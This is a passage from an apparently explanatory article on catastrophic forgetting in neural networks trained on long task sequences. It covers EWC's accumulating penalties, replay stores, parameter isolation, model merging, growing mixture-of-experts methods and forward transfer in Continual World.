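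Two extreme cases help explain this. Suppose every task uses the same 2,000 images, and any two tasks have different labels for 15 of them. Then R is 1, S is 0.985, and the loss on task 1 is 0.03 after two tasks and still 0.03 after a hundred. The loss stays the same because the network always gives the latest task's answers, which differ from the first task's on only 15 images.

Now suppose that each task has its own images and unrelated labels, and the relevant features overlap only slightly, so that R is 0.015 and S is 0. The loss after two tasks is again 0.03. But each new task shifts the network's answers on task 1 a little, and these shifts accumulate because no later task contains the data that would correct them.

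In the linear model, the rotating sequence had large long-run losses even though neighbouring tasks were similar, because its tasks drifted away from the first. Here the hundredth task is as similar to the first as the second task is.

### Deeper networks

A network's depth changes its features and therefore how the tasks relate to each other. Shan and colleagues compared networks with one to nine hidden layers on permuted and split task sequences. Permuted sequences shuffle a fixed fraction of the image pixels for each task, and split sequences divide the classes among the tasks.

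Deeper networks had less early forgetting on every benchmark. The comparison of long-run forgetting covers only permuted sequences with 5–15% of the pixels shuffled, where early forgetting was small. In those sequences τ increased with depth, so deeper networks kept forgetting for longer. The two effects partly cancelled out, so long-run forgetting varied much less with depth than early forgetting did, and it may have been lowest at an intermediate depth.

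Depth causes both effects by making the features of different tasks less alike. This lowers both R and S in these sequences and narrows the gap between them, so the second task causes less forgetting. But dissimilar tasks also have a longer τ, so someone who chose a depth from a two-task experiment would overestimate the benefit of extra layers.

When very few pixels were shuffled, the average loss sometimes peaked and then fell, and Shan and colleagues discarded the part after the peak before fitting the curve. The fitted level may therefore overstate the eventual loss in those sequences. Lee and colleagues also cite work by Mirzadeh and others that found the opposite effect of depth, with wider and shallower networks forgetting less. The theory assumes that networks are extremely wide at every depth, so it may not apply to the networks in that study.

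### How far the curve applies

The theory is exact only in the limit of infinite width, where hidden layers learn almost no new features. It also assumes that the network fits each new task with the smallest possible change to its weights, as it would under a strong penalty on weight changes. Shan and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of training networks on 15 tasks of classifying digits with fully shuffled pixels. The predicted accuracy on the first task was similar to that of networks trained with such a penalty or with a version of EWC that keeps information about all earlier tasks. Networks trained with plain gradient descent were less accurate. The predicted curve is therefore a better guide to networks with some protection against forgetting than to those without it, although Shan and colleagues report that the theory also gives a good qualitative account of gradient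 descent.

The losses are for the training images of task 1. In a check on two tasks with digit images, forgetting was similar on new images, but most of the long-run results have no such check. Squared error also differs from accuracy. With labels of +1 and −1, an answer counts as correct whenever the output has the right sign, so most answers could still be correct at a loss of 0.24.

The requirement that all pairs of tasks be equally related may be the hardest condition to meet outside the laboratory. It rules out gradual drift and any effect of order. Shan and colleagues say they neglected order because its effects are often small in common benchmarks, but two other studies show that it can matter. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, analysed a linear model in which the best order usually runs from the least representative task to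 the most typical one and keeps adjacent tasks dissimilar. In an experiment with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, Cao and colleagues instead found that forgetting of the first task fell when the two similar tasks were close together. The findings differ partly because Li and Hiratani optimized performance over the whole sequence, while Cao and colleagues tracked forgetting.

### Separate readouts

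The results so far are for networks with one readout for all tasks. If a network is always given the identity of the current task, it can have a separate readout for each task. A wide enough network then needn't forget anything, because it can learn a new task by training only a new readout, without changing the hidden layers. Shan and colleagues also analysed networks of limited width, with a very strong penalty on changes to the hidden layers. They found three outcomes, depending on the ratio of training examples per task to units in a hidden layer.

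| Examples per hidden unit | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No forgetting | Generalizes to new data, but errors grow sharply as the ratio nears 1 |
| Between 1 and a threshold | No forgetting | Fits the training data but fails on new data |
| Above the threshold | Some forgetting | Generalizes to new data |

In the middle range, the new readout can't fit task 2 by itself, so the hidden layer has to change. The penalty keeps these changes so small that the first readout is insensitive to them, which preserves performance on task 1. But the hidden layer doesn't learn features suited to task 2, so the second readout needs extremely large weights to fit the training examples, and it gives useless answers on anything else. Shan and colleagues call this "catastrophic anterograde interference", meaning that old learning prevents new learning.

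The threshold is 1/γ², where γ is a third measure of similarity that is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the second task shuffles 5% of the pixels in images of digits, the threshold is about 1.5 examples per hidden unit, and at 15% it is about 3.2. A network with 1,000 hidden units and 2,000 examples per task would therefore generalize at 5% and fail at 15%. With unrelated tasks, the threshold is so high that the network fails at almost any ratio of examples to hidden units above 1.

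Measuring only forgetting would give the failing network a perfect score. The failure appears at the second task, unlike the gradual decline in learning ability that can develop over many tasks. A weaker penalty avoids the failure but allows some forgetting. At the best setting, the test error on each task stayed close to that of a network trained on that task alone.

Shan and colleagues derived these results mainly for two tasks and one hidden layer. Networks with two hidden layers, trained by gradient descent, showed the same three outcomes. The researchers also tested longer sequences by inserting up to three intermediate datasets that mixed examples from the two tasks, without introducing a third task. These datasets narrowed the range in which the network failed.

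## Why protection methods weaken as tasks accumulate

Methods that protect old tasks all rely on a limited resource, such as unused weights or memory for stored examples. Two tasks seldom use it up, so a two-task experiment usually tests a method before that resource runs short. The table gives one simple worked example for each type of method.

| Method | Limited resource | After two tasks | After many tasks |
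|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | How far a weight moves towards the value that suits the newest task | 1/2 of the way | 1/100 of the way at task 100 |
| Replay with a store of 2,000 examples | Examples per task | 1,000 | 20 after 100 tasks |
| Parameter isolation, with half the free weights going to each task | Free weights | 25% | 0.1% after ten tasks |
| Orthogonal updates, with 20 of 512 directions going to each task | Free directions | 472 | 12 after 25 tasks |

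### How EWC's penalties add up

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived EWC from Bayes' rule. Given the data from tasks A and B, the log probability of a weight setting θ is

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A).

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed, and the last term doesn't depend on θ. The middle term contains everything the network learned from A. EWC approximates p(θ | A) with a bell curve centred on θ*₁, the weights after the first task. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which gives EWC's penalty on changes to important weights.

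As *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out, the original derivation covers only this two-task case. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to the solutions for both A and B, with one penalty for each. Continuing in the same way, the network minimizes at task T

L_T(θ) + (λ/2) Σₜ Σᵢ Fₜᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ₜᵢ)²,

where t runs over all T − 1 earlier tasks, and θ*ₜ and Fₜ are the weights and importances recorded after task t. There is one penalty at task 2 and there are 99 at task 100. Each penalty also needs its own copy of the old weights and their importances. For a network with 10 million weights, that means storing 20 million numbers after one task and about 2 billion after 99.

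A single weight shows how the penalties build up. Let its loss on each task be ½(θ − a)², where a is the best value for that task, and let λ and all the importances be 1. If the best value is 0 for every earlier task and 1 for the newest, the weight settles at 1/2 during task 2 and at 1/100 during task 100. Joint training on all 100 tasks would also settle at 1/100, because 0 is best for 99 of them, so this resistance to change isn't a mistake in itself. But EWC relies on other weights being free to learn the new task, and each penalty makes every weight that its task used harder to change.

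Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, found a separate problem with where the penalties are centred. The network reached θ*₂, its weights after the second task, while the first penalty was pulling it towards θ*₁. A penalty centred on θ*₂ therefore already contains information from task 1, and adding another centred on θ*₁ counts that information twice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had correctly noted that two quadratic penalties add up to a single one, but the combined penalty is centred on a point between θ*₁ and θ*₂. The Bayesian derivation requires one penalty centred on θ*₂, with the importances of both tasks added together.

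The error is easy to calculate for the single weight. If the tasks have different best values a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, EWC sets the weight after two tasks to the average of a₁ and a₂, exactly as joint training would. After three tasks, EWC sets it to a₁/2 + a₂/6 + a₃/3, while joint training would set it to the average of all three values. The table extends the calculation to 100 tasks.

| Influence on the weight | EWC after 2 tasks | EWC after 3 tasks | EWC after 100 tasks | Joint training on 100 tasks |
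|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| Task 2 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 1% |
| Task 3 | – | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| Task 50 | – | – | 0.04% | 1% |
| Task 100 | – | – | 1% | 1% |

The first task keeps half of the influence however long the sequence becomes, which is 1.5 times its fair share after three tasks and 50 times after a hundred. A two-task experiment can't reveal this error because EWC and joint training agree when there are only two tasks.

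Huszár recommends a single penalty centred on the latest weights, which in this example reproduces joint training exactly. He adds that larger values of λ for later tasks would offset some of the bias in the original version. The EWC team replied in 2018 that their penalty was empirically valid. But good results on short sequences wouldn't show that it works on long ones, because the bias in the example grows with the number of tasks.

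Online EWC keeps a single penalty and also lets old importances fade. After each task it updates the importances by the rule

F_new total = γ · F_old total + F_latest task,

where γ is usually a little below 1. As *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) explains, this version stores only the latest weights, so its memory use doesn't grow. With γ = 0.9, the total stiffness of the single weight can't exceed 10, and the newest task always has at least 1/11 of the influence, or about 9%. In exchange, old tasks lose about 9% of their remaining influence with every further task. After 50 more tasks, less than 1% of it is left. Online EWC can still perform well on old tasks if the solutions to new ones also work for them.

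### EWC over 10, 20 and 100 tasks

*MEAL* compares the two versions of EWC on task sequences of different lengths. In its main environment, two agents cook and deliver onion soup together in a simulated kitchen, and each task has a new kitchen layout. A score of 1 matches the estimated best that one agent could do alone, so two agents that cooperate well can score higher. The network is given the identity of the current kitchen and has a separate output layer for each one. These are the scores for the easiest kitchens, averaged over all tasks at the end of training.

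| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Online EWC | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.45 |

The ranking depended on the number of tasks. After ten tasks, the difference was within the margin of error, so an experimenter who stopped there would have had no reason to choose online EWC. After 100 tasks, online EWC scored six times as high. The gap was already large at 20 tasks, where it appeared with all three reinforcement learning algorithms that MEAL tested. It was smallest with HAPPO, at 1.47 against 1.80.

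EWC declined because it had trouble learning new kitchens, not because it forgot old ones. In the 20-task runs, its forgetting score was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forward transfer, which MEAL measures as speed of learning relative to a fresh network, was −0.58 for EWC and −0.21 for online EWC. In a 100-task run with kitchens of medium difficulty, EWC's average performance stopped rising after about 20 tasks, while online EWC's kept improving.

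This result supports Huszár's recommendation but doesn't prove that double-counting caused the decline. Online EWC centres its penalty differently from the original and also lets old importances fade, here with γ = 0.9. A run with a single penalty and no fading would separate the two effects. MEAL also lists one value of λ for EWC across its experiments, and a weaker penalty might have worked better on the longer sequence.

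Fading can also do harm. MEAL tests the same fading in memory aware synapses (MAS), a related method that judges a weight's importance by its effect on the network's output. Over 20 easy kitchens, MAS scored 1.63 with fading and 1.28 without it. But it scored lower with fading on medium kitchens (0.76 against 1.07) and hard ones (0.53 against 0.81), where its forgetting scores were 0.22 and 0.29 with fading and close to zero without it.

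A network can also become worse at learning without any penalty. MEAL trained agents naively on a sequence of ten kitchens and repeated it ten times, for 100 training periods in all. On average, the area under the learning curve was 20% smaller in the later rounds than in the first, and the share of inactive units rose from 41% to 51%. Most of the decline appeared within three rounds, though agents relearned two of the kitchens about as well as before. MEAL suggests that the separate output layers may have kept the decline smaller than in earlier studies by other groups.

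Long runs like these used to be impractical in reinforcement learning because most benchmarks simulated their environments on ordinary processors. MEAL runs the simulation on a graphics processor (GPU), so 100 tasks and 10 billion steps took about four hours on a single GPU. Longer sequences also need more testing. An experimenter who tests every task after each stage of training needs four tests for two tasks and 10,000 for a hundred.

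### A fixed store of examples

Replay needs a store of old examples and the time to train on them. If the store has room for 2,000 examples and each task has ten classes, the network keeps 100 examples per class after two tasks and two per class after a hundred. Two examples can hardly represent the variety within a class. Keeping 1,000 examples for every task would avoid this, but the store would hold 100,000 examples after a hundred tasks.

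Storage is cheap, so training time is often the tighter limit. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, put the price of storing a terabyte at less than $25 a month, while a server with eight GPUs can cost more than $30 an hour. If old examples make up half of every training batch, the first task gets 50% of each batch while the network learns task 2, but by task 100 each old task gets only about 0.5%. The network would train more on old tasks if it used every stored example, but each new task would then take longer and its own data would be a smaller part of the mixture.

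MEAL tests A-GEM, a method that stores 100,000 steps of play and uses them to adjust updates that would interfere with earlier tasks. If divided equally among 20 tasks, the store holds only about 5,000 steps per kitchen, although the agents trained for 100 million steps on each. On easy kitchens, A-GEM had a forgetting score of 0.41, compared with 0.70 for naive training and zero for online EWC.

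Cho and colleagues compared replay methods on two task sequences made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. One sequence had ten tasks of ten classes, and the other had 20 tasks of five. The networks had to choose among all the classes seen so far. Each method stored either 20 images per class (4% of the training data) or 200 (40%).

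| Accuracy, in % | 4% stored, 10 tasks | 4% stored, 20 tasks | 40% stored, 10 tasks | 40% stored, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 55.9 | 73.5 | 71.8 |
| DER | 64.0 | 55.4 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| MEMO | 62.0 | 54.6 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| WA | 61.3 | 52.4 | 71.4 | 70.4 |
| BiC | 53.7 | 45.2 | 69.2 | 69.0 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 45.3 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| Simple replay | 48.6 | 44.7 | 71.6 | 70.9 |

With the small store, doubling the number of tasks lowered every score by 4 to 10 points but hardly changed the ranking. The only change was that BiC fell about 0.1 points behind iCaRL. FOSTER, DER and MEMO, which enlarge the network during training, remained the top three. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 17.6 points to 11.2.

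With the large store, the scores fell by less than 4 points, but the order changed more. MEMO dropped from second to fifth, and simple replay rose from fifth to third. But all seven methods were within 3 points of one another at 20 tasks, and the standard errors at ten tasks were around one point, so much of this reordering could be due to chance.

Cho and colleagues also tested their own method, which partly resets little-used weights and averages the weights over training. With the small store it lost 2.4 points, less than any method in the table. Its result with the large store is unclear. They report 76.7% for 20 tasks and call this a gain of 0.2 points, but their ten-task score was 74.5%, which would make the gain 2.2 points.

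The comparison doesn't isolate the number of tasks, since each of the 20 tasks has half as many classes as each of the ten. Any benchmark that divides a fixed dataset into tasks has this problem. The effect of the larger store is clearer. It reduced forgetting, but most methods became less accurate on new tasks as the store grew. One likely reason is that new data become a small part of the training mixture. If a network keeps 200 images per class and trains on all of them, new images make up 22% of the mixture in the last of ten tasks and 12% in the last of 20.

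Starting from the old weights can be a disadvantage when enough data is stored. Over ten tasks with 4% of the data stored, simple replay scored 48.6%, and a network retrained from scratch at each task on the same data scored 46.2%. With 80% stored, retraining scored 78.9% and replay 75.7%. A larger store therefore prevents much of the forgetting, but it doesn't make continual learning as good as retraining.

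### Reserved weights and protected directions

If parameter isolation freezes half of the remaining free weights for each task, the first task in a network with 10 million weights gets 5 million and the tenth gets fewer than 10,000. The tenth task can still use the frozen weights, which helps if earlier tasks have produced useful features, but it can't adapt them. Equal shares would avoid this imbalance, but the designer would have to know the number of tasks in advance, and each task in a sequence of 100 would get only 1% of the weights.

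After each task, PackNet removes the less useful weights, freezes the rest for that task, and makes the removed ones available to the next. Over 20 tasks in MEAL, it had the highest score at all three levels of difficulty and no measurable forgetting. The benchmark compares 10 and 100 tasks only for the two versions of EWC, so it gives no evidence of when PackNet would run out of free weights.

Orthogonal-gradient methods let every task change all the weights, but only in certain directions. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, changing W by ΔW leaves the output for x the same whenever ΔW · x = 0. These methods record the directions that old tasks' inputs occupy and remove them from each update. This prevents the weight changes that cause forgetting in the linear model.

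A layer with 512 inputs has 512 independent directions. If each task occupies 20 new ones, 12 are left after 25 tasks, which is too few for the next. Similar tasks use up directions more slowly. If half of each later task's directions are already occupied, the layer has room for 50 tasks. But the network can't change how it responds along the occupied directions, so it can't fully learn a task that needs different outputs for the same features.

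Similar limits apply to continual model merging, in which developers fine-tune a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each task and combine the copies one at a time as they arrive, usually without access to the training data. In *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution*, Qiu, Wu and Tan (2026) compared methods on groups of 8, 14 and 20 image classification tasks, using three versions of the pretrained model CLIP and ten task orders. The table shows, for one CLIP version, how far each method fell short of keeping a separate fine-tuned model for every task.

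| Shortfall in accuracy, in points | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADE-IT (adds a module only when it differs enough from existing ones) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 8.4 |
| MINGLE (adds a module for every task) | 4.6 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| OPCM (fixed size, orthogonal changes) | 14.9 | 17.4 | 24.1 |
| Training one model on each task in turn | 10.6 | 21.9 | 27.2 |

OPCM removes the parts of each new copy's weight changes that lie along directions earlier changes have already used. Its backward transfer worsened only slightly, from −6.3 points with 8 tasks to −7.8 with 20. The rest of the shortfall, about 9 points with 8 tasks and 17 with 20, is accuracy that OPCM had already lost when it merged each model. Most of the additional loss therefore occurred as new models joined, as expected if free directions were running out. But the larger groups contain different datasets, which may also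 be harder to merge.

The three leading merging methods kept the same order at every length and in all three versions of CLIP, but the ranking below them changed. In the version shown in the table, Continual LoRA-WEMoE ranked fourth of eight merging methods on 8 tasks and last on 20, where it did worse than the pretrained model without fine-tuning. Its results varied widely with task order. Training one model on the tasks in turn beat OPCM on 8 tasks in all three versions, but did worse than OPCM on 14 tasks in all three and on 20 tasks in two. Testing on 8 tasks alone would have identified the best method overall, but would not have shown that OPCM usually beats ordinary sequential training on longer sequences.

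### Models that grow

A system that adds a module of new weights for each task can keep its old weights fixed and still have capacity to learn, but its memory use grows with the number of tasks. If the system isn't told which task an input belongs to, it must also choose among more modules as tasks accumulate. A random choice is right 50% of the time with two modules and 1% of the time with a hundred.

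MINGLE adds a module for each task and trains a gate to control how much that module contributes to the output. In MADE-IT, Qiu and colleagues try to slow the growth in the number of modules by comparing the main directions of weight change in a new module with those in existing ones. If the overlap is large enough, MADE-IT merges the new module into the most similar old one. Most modules in early layers end up shared, while more stay separate in later layers. At test time, MADE-IT chooses modules by how closely an input's features align with each module's directions, which requires no further training.

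CaRE, the method in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*, starts with a pretrained image model. For each task, it adds three small parts to every layer: an adapter that modifies the features, a classifier for the task's classes, and a router that chooses among adapters. It then freezes them. For each image, CaRE runs every task's classifier at each layer and uses the routers paired with the two most confident classifiers. Each of these routers activates three adapters. Another adapter, shared by all tasks, is always active and changes slowly as new tasks arrive.

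Freezing the adapters for old tasks isn't enough, because the system can still perform badly by activating the wrong ones. CaRE reached 68.3% accuracy after 100 tasks. Accuracy fell to 58.3% when a single guess about the task replaced the choice of adapters at each layer, and to 44.0% when one expanding router replaced the separate ones.

Memory use can grow faster than the number of tasks. CaRE adds a router to each layer for every new task, and each router has one output for every task learned up to that point. As a result, 100 routers have 5,050 outputs per layer and 301 routers have 45,451. The 12-layer model in the experiments would have about 47 million router weights after 100 tasks and about 420 million after 301, compared with about 86 million weights in the pretrained model. CaRE uses only a few routers for any one image, but it still has to run the classifiers for every task.

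Testing image classifiers on hundreds of tasks also requires a larger dataset. CIFAR-100 would leave one class per task in a sequence of 100, so CaRE introduces OmniBenchmark-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 189,000 images. It also reports results for shorter sequences on established datasets. The table gives final accuracy for six of the methods, including on ObjectNet, a set of 200 object classes divided into 10, 20 or 50 tasks.

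| Final accuracy, in % | ObjectNet, 10 tasks | ObjectNet, 20 tasks | ObjectNet, 50 tasks | OmniBenchmark-1K, 100 tasks | OmniBenchmark-1K, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRE | 67.6 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 67.5 |
| TUNA | 66.3 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 59.1 |
| MoAL | 65.3 | 60.3 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 27.0 |
| MOS | 65.1 | 63.6 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| SSIAT | 62.5 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| APER-Adapter | 57.4 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 |

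CaRE stayed in first place, but the ranking below it changed considerably between 10 and 50 tasks. Of the twelve methods that the CaRE paper compares at both lengths on ObjectNet, MoAL fell from third to eleventh and SSIAT rose from fifth to second. On ImageNet-R, a dataset of artistic and other unusual pictures of objects, the top three kept their order, while MoAL fell from fourth to ninth. Between 100 and 200 tasks on OmniBenchmark-1K, the twelve methods kept their order except that SSIAT and APER-Adapter swapped places.

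The ranking depended on the dataset as well as the length of the task sequence. MOS was seventh on ObjectNet with 50 tasks but second on OmniBenchmark-1K with 100. The measure of success can also change which method ranks first. On an older benchmark with 60 tasks, CaRE had slightly higher accuracy at the end of the sequence, 77.7% against 77.2% for MOS, but MOS was slightly ahead when accuracy was averaged over every stage of training.

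In the longest test, the first task had 100 classes and each of the next 300 had three. CaRE again had the highest accuracy. APER-Adapter scored 63.0% both in this sequence of 301 tasks and in one of 151 that also began with 100 classes. It uses one shared adapter and compares each image with a stored prototype for every class, which may explain why it made no difference how the later classes were divided into tasks. SSIAT's accuracy was more than 5 points lower with 301 tasks than with 151, and EASE, another method that adds adapters, overtook it.

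The comparisons on long sequences also omit some methods that might fail on them. CaRE tested five further methods only on short sequences, because each had incompatible software, needed too much compute or became unstable in training as tasks accumulated. If a method is left out because its training fails on long sequences, the published ranking understates how much length matters.

All of CaRE's comparisons use a single random order of classes. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the accuracy of one strong replay method had a standard deviation of 5.6 across 120 orders of the same tasks. Using the same order for every method makes a comparison fairer, but a different order could still favour a different method. CaRE's lead of 1.2 points on ObjectNet with 10 tasks is therefore weak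 evidence that it is better at that length. MoAL's loss of 25 points between 10 and 50 tasks is much harder to attribute to class order.

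## Transfer measured in pairs and transfer along a chain

A system that keeps learning should retain old tasks and also use them to learn new ones faster. Researchers often measure this forward transfer in pairs of tasks. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025), for example, reports positive transfer between nearly all pairs of its tasks, though some memory tasks benefited reliably mainly from other memory tasks. Such pairwise results can overstate how much transfer occurs over a long sequence. In 2021 experiments with simulated robots, most methods learned new tasks in a long sequence far more slowly than would be expected after training only on the most helpful earlier task.

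### From a table of pairs to a prediction

To fill in one cell of a transfer table, an experimenter trains a network on task A and then on task C, and compares its progress on C with that of a new network that trains only on C. In reinforcement learning, progress usually means the average success rate over the whole training period, which is higher when the network learns quickly. If S is this average after training on A, and S₀ is the average for the new network, then

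forward transfer = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀).

For example, if a new network averages 50% on C and a network that already knows A averages 70%, the transfer from A to C is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Transfer can be at most 1, but it can fall far below −1 when earlier training hurts performance. If a new network averages 90% on an easy task and a previously trained one averages only 45%, transfer is −0.45/0.1 = −4.5.

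Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, used such a table to predict transfer along a sequence. For each task, they took the highest transfer from any earlier task, using zero for the first task, and averaged these values over the sequence. They call the result the reference forward transfer. A network could exceed it by combining what it learned from several tasks.

### Twenty robot tasks

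Continual World has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a window, pressing a handle and unplugging a peg. The network receives 12 numbers for the positions of the gripper and objects, and it trains on each task for a million steps. The shorter benchmark contains each task once, and the longer one repeats the sequence, with a new output layer each time.

Most of the 100 values in the transfer table were positive, with an average of 0.28. Transfer depended more on the second task than on the first. Almost any earlier task helped with unplugging a peg, where transfer averaged 0.52, while transfer to pushing an object averaged −0.05.

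The table predicts a transfer of 0.46 for the 20-task sequence. The same calculation gives about 0.42 for the first ten tasks and 0.50 for the second ten. The prediction rises because each repeated task comes after all ten tasks, including its own first occurrence.

| Forward transfer | First ten tasks | Second ten tasks | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from pairs | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Naive sequential training | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
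| PackNet | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Transfer fell in the second half for every method tested. With naive training, it was lower the second time for nine of the ten tasks. With EWC, it fell from about zero to −0.39. PackNet's decline may be larger than the table shows, since the paper's per-task figures average 0.14 in the second half. Most of that decline came from three of the last four tasks, by which point PackNet had few free weights left.

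The drop on repeated tasks can't be due to the simplest cause of poor transfer, a lack of relevant earlier learning, because the network had already learned those tasks. PackNet could still perform the old versions. Forgetting may explain why naive training lost its advantage, but it doesn't by itself explain why four of the ten repeated tasks took longer to learn than they would have with a new network.

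Transfer is low partly because the learning algorithm discards its stored experience and takes 10,000 random actions whenever the task changes. Even when the network trained on the same task twice in a row, average transfer was only 0.38. In a version with a single output layer, it rose from 0.38 to 0.58 when the algorithm kept its experience, and to 0.61 when it skipped the random actions. But the algorithm was reset in the same way in the pairs and the long sequence, so the resets can't account for the gap between 0.38 and 0.08. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the network may have lost some of its ability to learn, or that methods for preventing forgetting may hinder exploration.

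Small differences in these results mean little. Transfer to the first task should be zero, since nothing came before it, but it was 0.13 for naive training and −0.49 for PackNet. The standard task order also seems to have been favourable. Over 20 random orders of the ten tasks, average transfer was 0.17 for naive training and −0.04 for PackNet.

### An unhelpful task in between

Continual World also tested eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, to see how a chain loses transfer. In each sequence, A helped with C much more than B did. A network that used its earlier training well would learn C at least as fast after A and B as after A alone.

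| Training before C | Average transfer to C |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.57 |
| B only | 0.06 |
| A then B, naive training | 0.40 |
| A then B, PackNet | 0.19 |
| A then B, EWC | 0.08 |
| A then B, replay of all earlier data | −0.74 |

The average for naive training combines two very different outcomes. In four of the sequences, B did almost no damage, while in the other four at least half of the benefit disappeared. For example, learning to use a hammer gave a transfer of 0.64 to closing a tap, but only 0.06 if the network learned to close a window in between.

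PackNet kept everything it had learned from A, but on average less of the benefit carried over to C than with naive training. So preserving old knowledge is not enough to make it useful for a new task. Transfer may be lower because the network starts C in the configuration it used for B.

The drop from 0.57 to 0.40 may overstate the effect of B. The researchers chose the sequences because A had a high score in the transfer table, and some of those scores were probably high by chance. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because all of them were tested on the same eight sequences.

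### Which parts of the agent carry transfer

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, examined where transfer comes from. Their algorithm trains two networks, an actor that chooses the robot's movements and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. They carried over one component at a time across all 100 pairs of tasks. The critic alone gave a transfer of 0.20, and the actor alone gave 0.06. Using the old policy instead of random actions for the first 10,000 steps gave 0.09. Carrying over all three gave 0.35, the sum of the separate effects.

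This worked only when the critic's earlier layers could also change. When the researchers froze all of its layers except the last, transfer fell to −1.29 and was negative for every pair. The critic's old weights were therefore useful mainly as a starting point for further training.

Some effects appeared only in longer sequences. Behavioural cloning stores examples of how the actor responded in earlier tasks and penalizes later changes to those responses. In pairs of tasks it hardly affected transfer, which was 0.37 with cloning and 0.35 without. But over ten tasks, transfer was 0.41 with cloning and 0.31 with naive training, and over 20 tasks it was 0.36 and 0.19.

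Pairs of tasks also can't show which old policy an agent should explore with, because there is only one. In a longer sequence, the agent can use the most recent policy, or try them all and pick the one that earns the most reward. With EWC over 20 tasks, exploring with the most recent policy gave a transfer of −0.14, no better than random actions, while exploring with the highest-earning one gave 0.28.

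ClonEx-SAC, a method that combines cloning with this search for the best old policy, achieved a transfer of 0.44 over ten tasks and 0.54 over 20. A new transfer table that allowed for better exploration predicted 0.44 and 0.55. Transfer along a chain can therefore match what the pairs predict, at least on this benchmark. But the prediction assumes that the network draws on the most helpful earlier task, and ClonEx-SAC had to keep every old policy and test each one to find it. The search was also easier in the longer sequence because tasks repeated, so the agent already had a policy for a task when it came up again.

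### Whether general features accumulate

Reinforcement learning complicates these results because an agent's old knowledge also changes which data it collects. In image classification, the training data for each task are fixed. By 2022, several studies of image classifiers had concluded that very little forgetting happens in a network's features. They relied on linear probing, which means freezing the network, training a new output layer on an old task and measuring the accuracy. This recovered much of the accuracy that the network seemed to have lost.

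Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argued that this conclusion depends on the measure. Suppose that a probe scores 70% on task 6 before the network has trained on it, because features from the first five tasks are already useful. It scores 80% right after training and 71% at the end of the sequence. A loss of 9 points looks mild, but training on task 6 had added only 10. They therefore define

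relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after − accuracy just before),

which is 90% in this example.

Researchers divided MiniImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained a network on 19 of the tasks and kept the last for testing. The network's features lost far fewer points to forgetting than its answers did, but both lost almost all of what each task had added, except on the first few tasks.

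Even the knowledge that was still useful for a task at the end of the sequence came almost entirely from later tasks. Hess and colleagues trained further networks on the same sequence, leaving out one task each time. For tasks 2 to 9, a network that had just trained on the task scored 12 to 17 points higher on it than the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was about 2 points or less.

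This loss also affects tasks the network has never seen. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the combined features of all the copies. The copies came from the same naive training, so this ensemble's only advantage was that it forgot nothing. Between the first task and the last, its accuracy on the unseen task improved by 27.4%, compared with 9.3% for the final network alone. The ensemble has many more features, but the conclusion held when the researchers reduced the number of features. An ensemble needs more computation with every task, so they use it only to measure the effect of forgetting.

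The next table includes what the networks learned from the first task, which makes the gap between the ensemble and naive training look smaller.

| Method | Gain on the unseen task over an untrained network, in points |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of saved copies | 36.5 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 32.1 |
| MAS | 25.9 |
| Naive sequential training | 24.9 |
| Replay with 20 images per class | 24.7 |
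| PackNet | 19.5 |

PackNet again forgot nothing but transferred the least to later tasks. Hess and colleagues think that its separate sets of weights make one task's features unlike another's, and so harder to reuse. Learning without Forgetting came closest to the ensemble. Like behavioural cloning, it penalizes changes to the network's outputs but lets individual weights change. Such methods may better preserve knowledge in a form that later tasks can use, although the evidence comes from two small benchmarks.

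### Newer tests of long sequences

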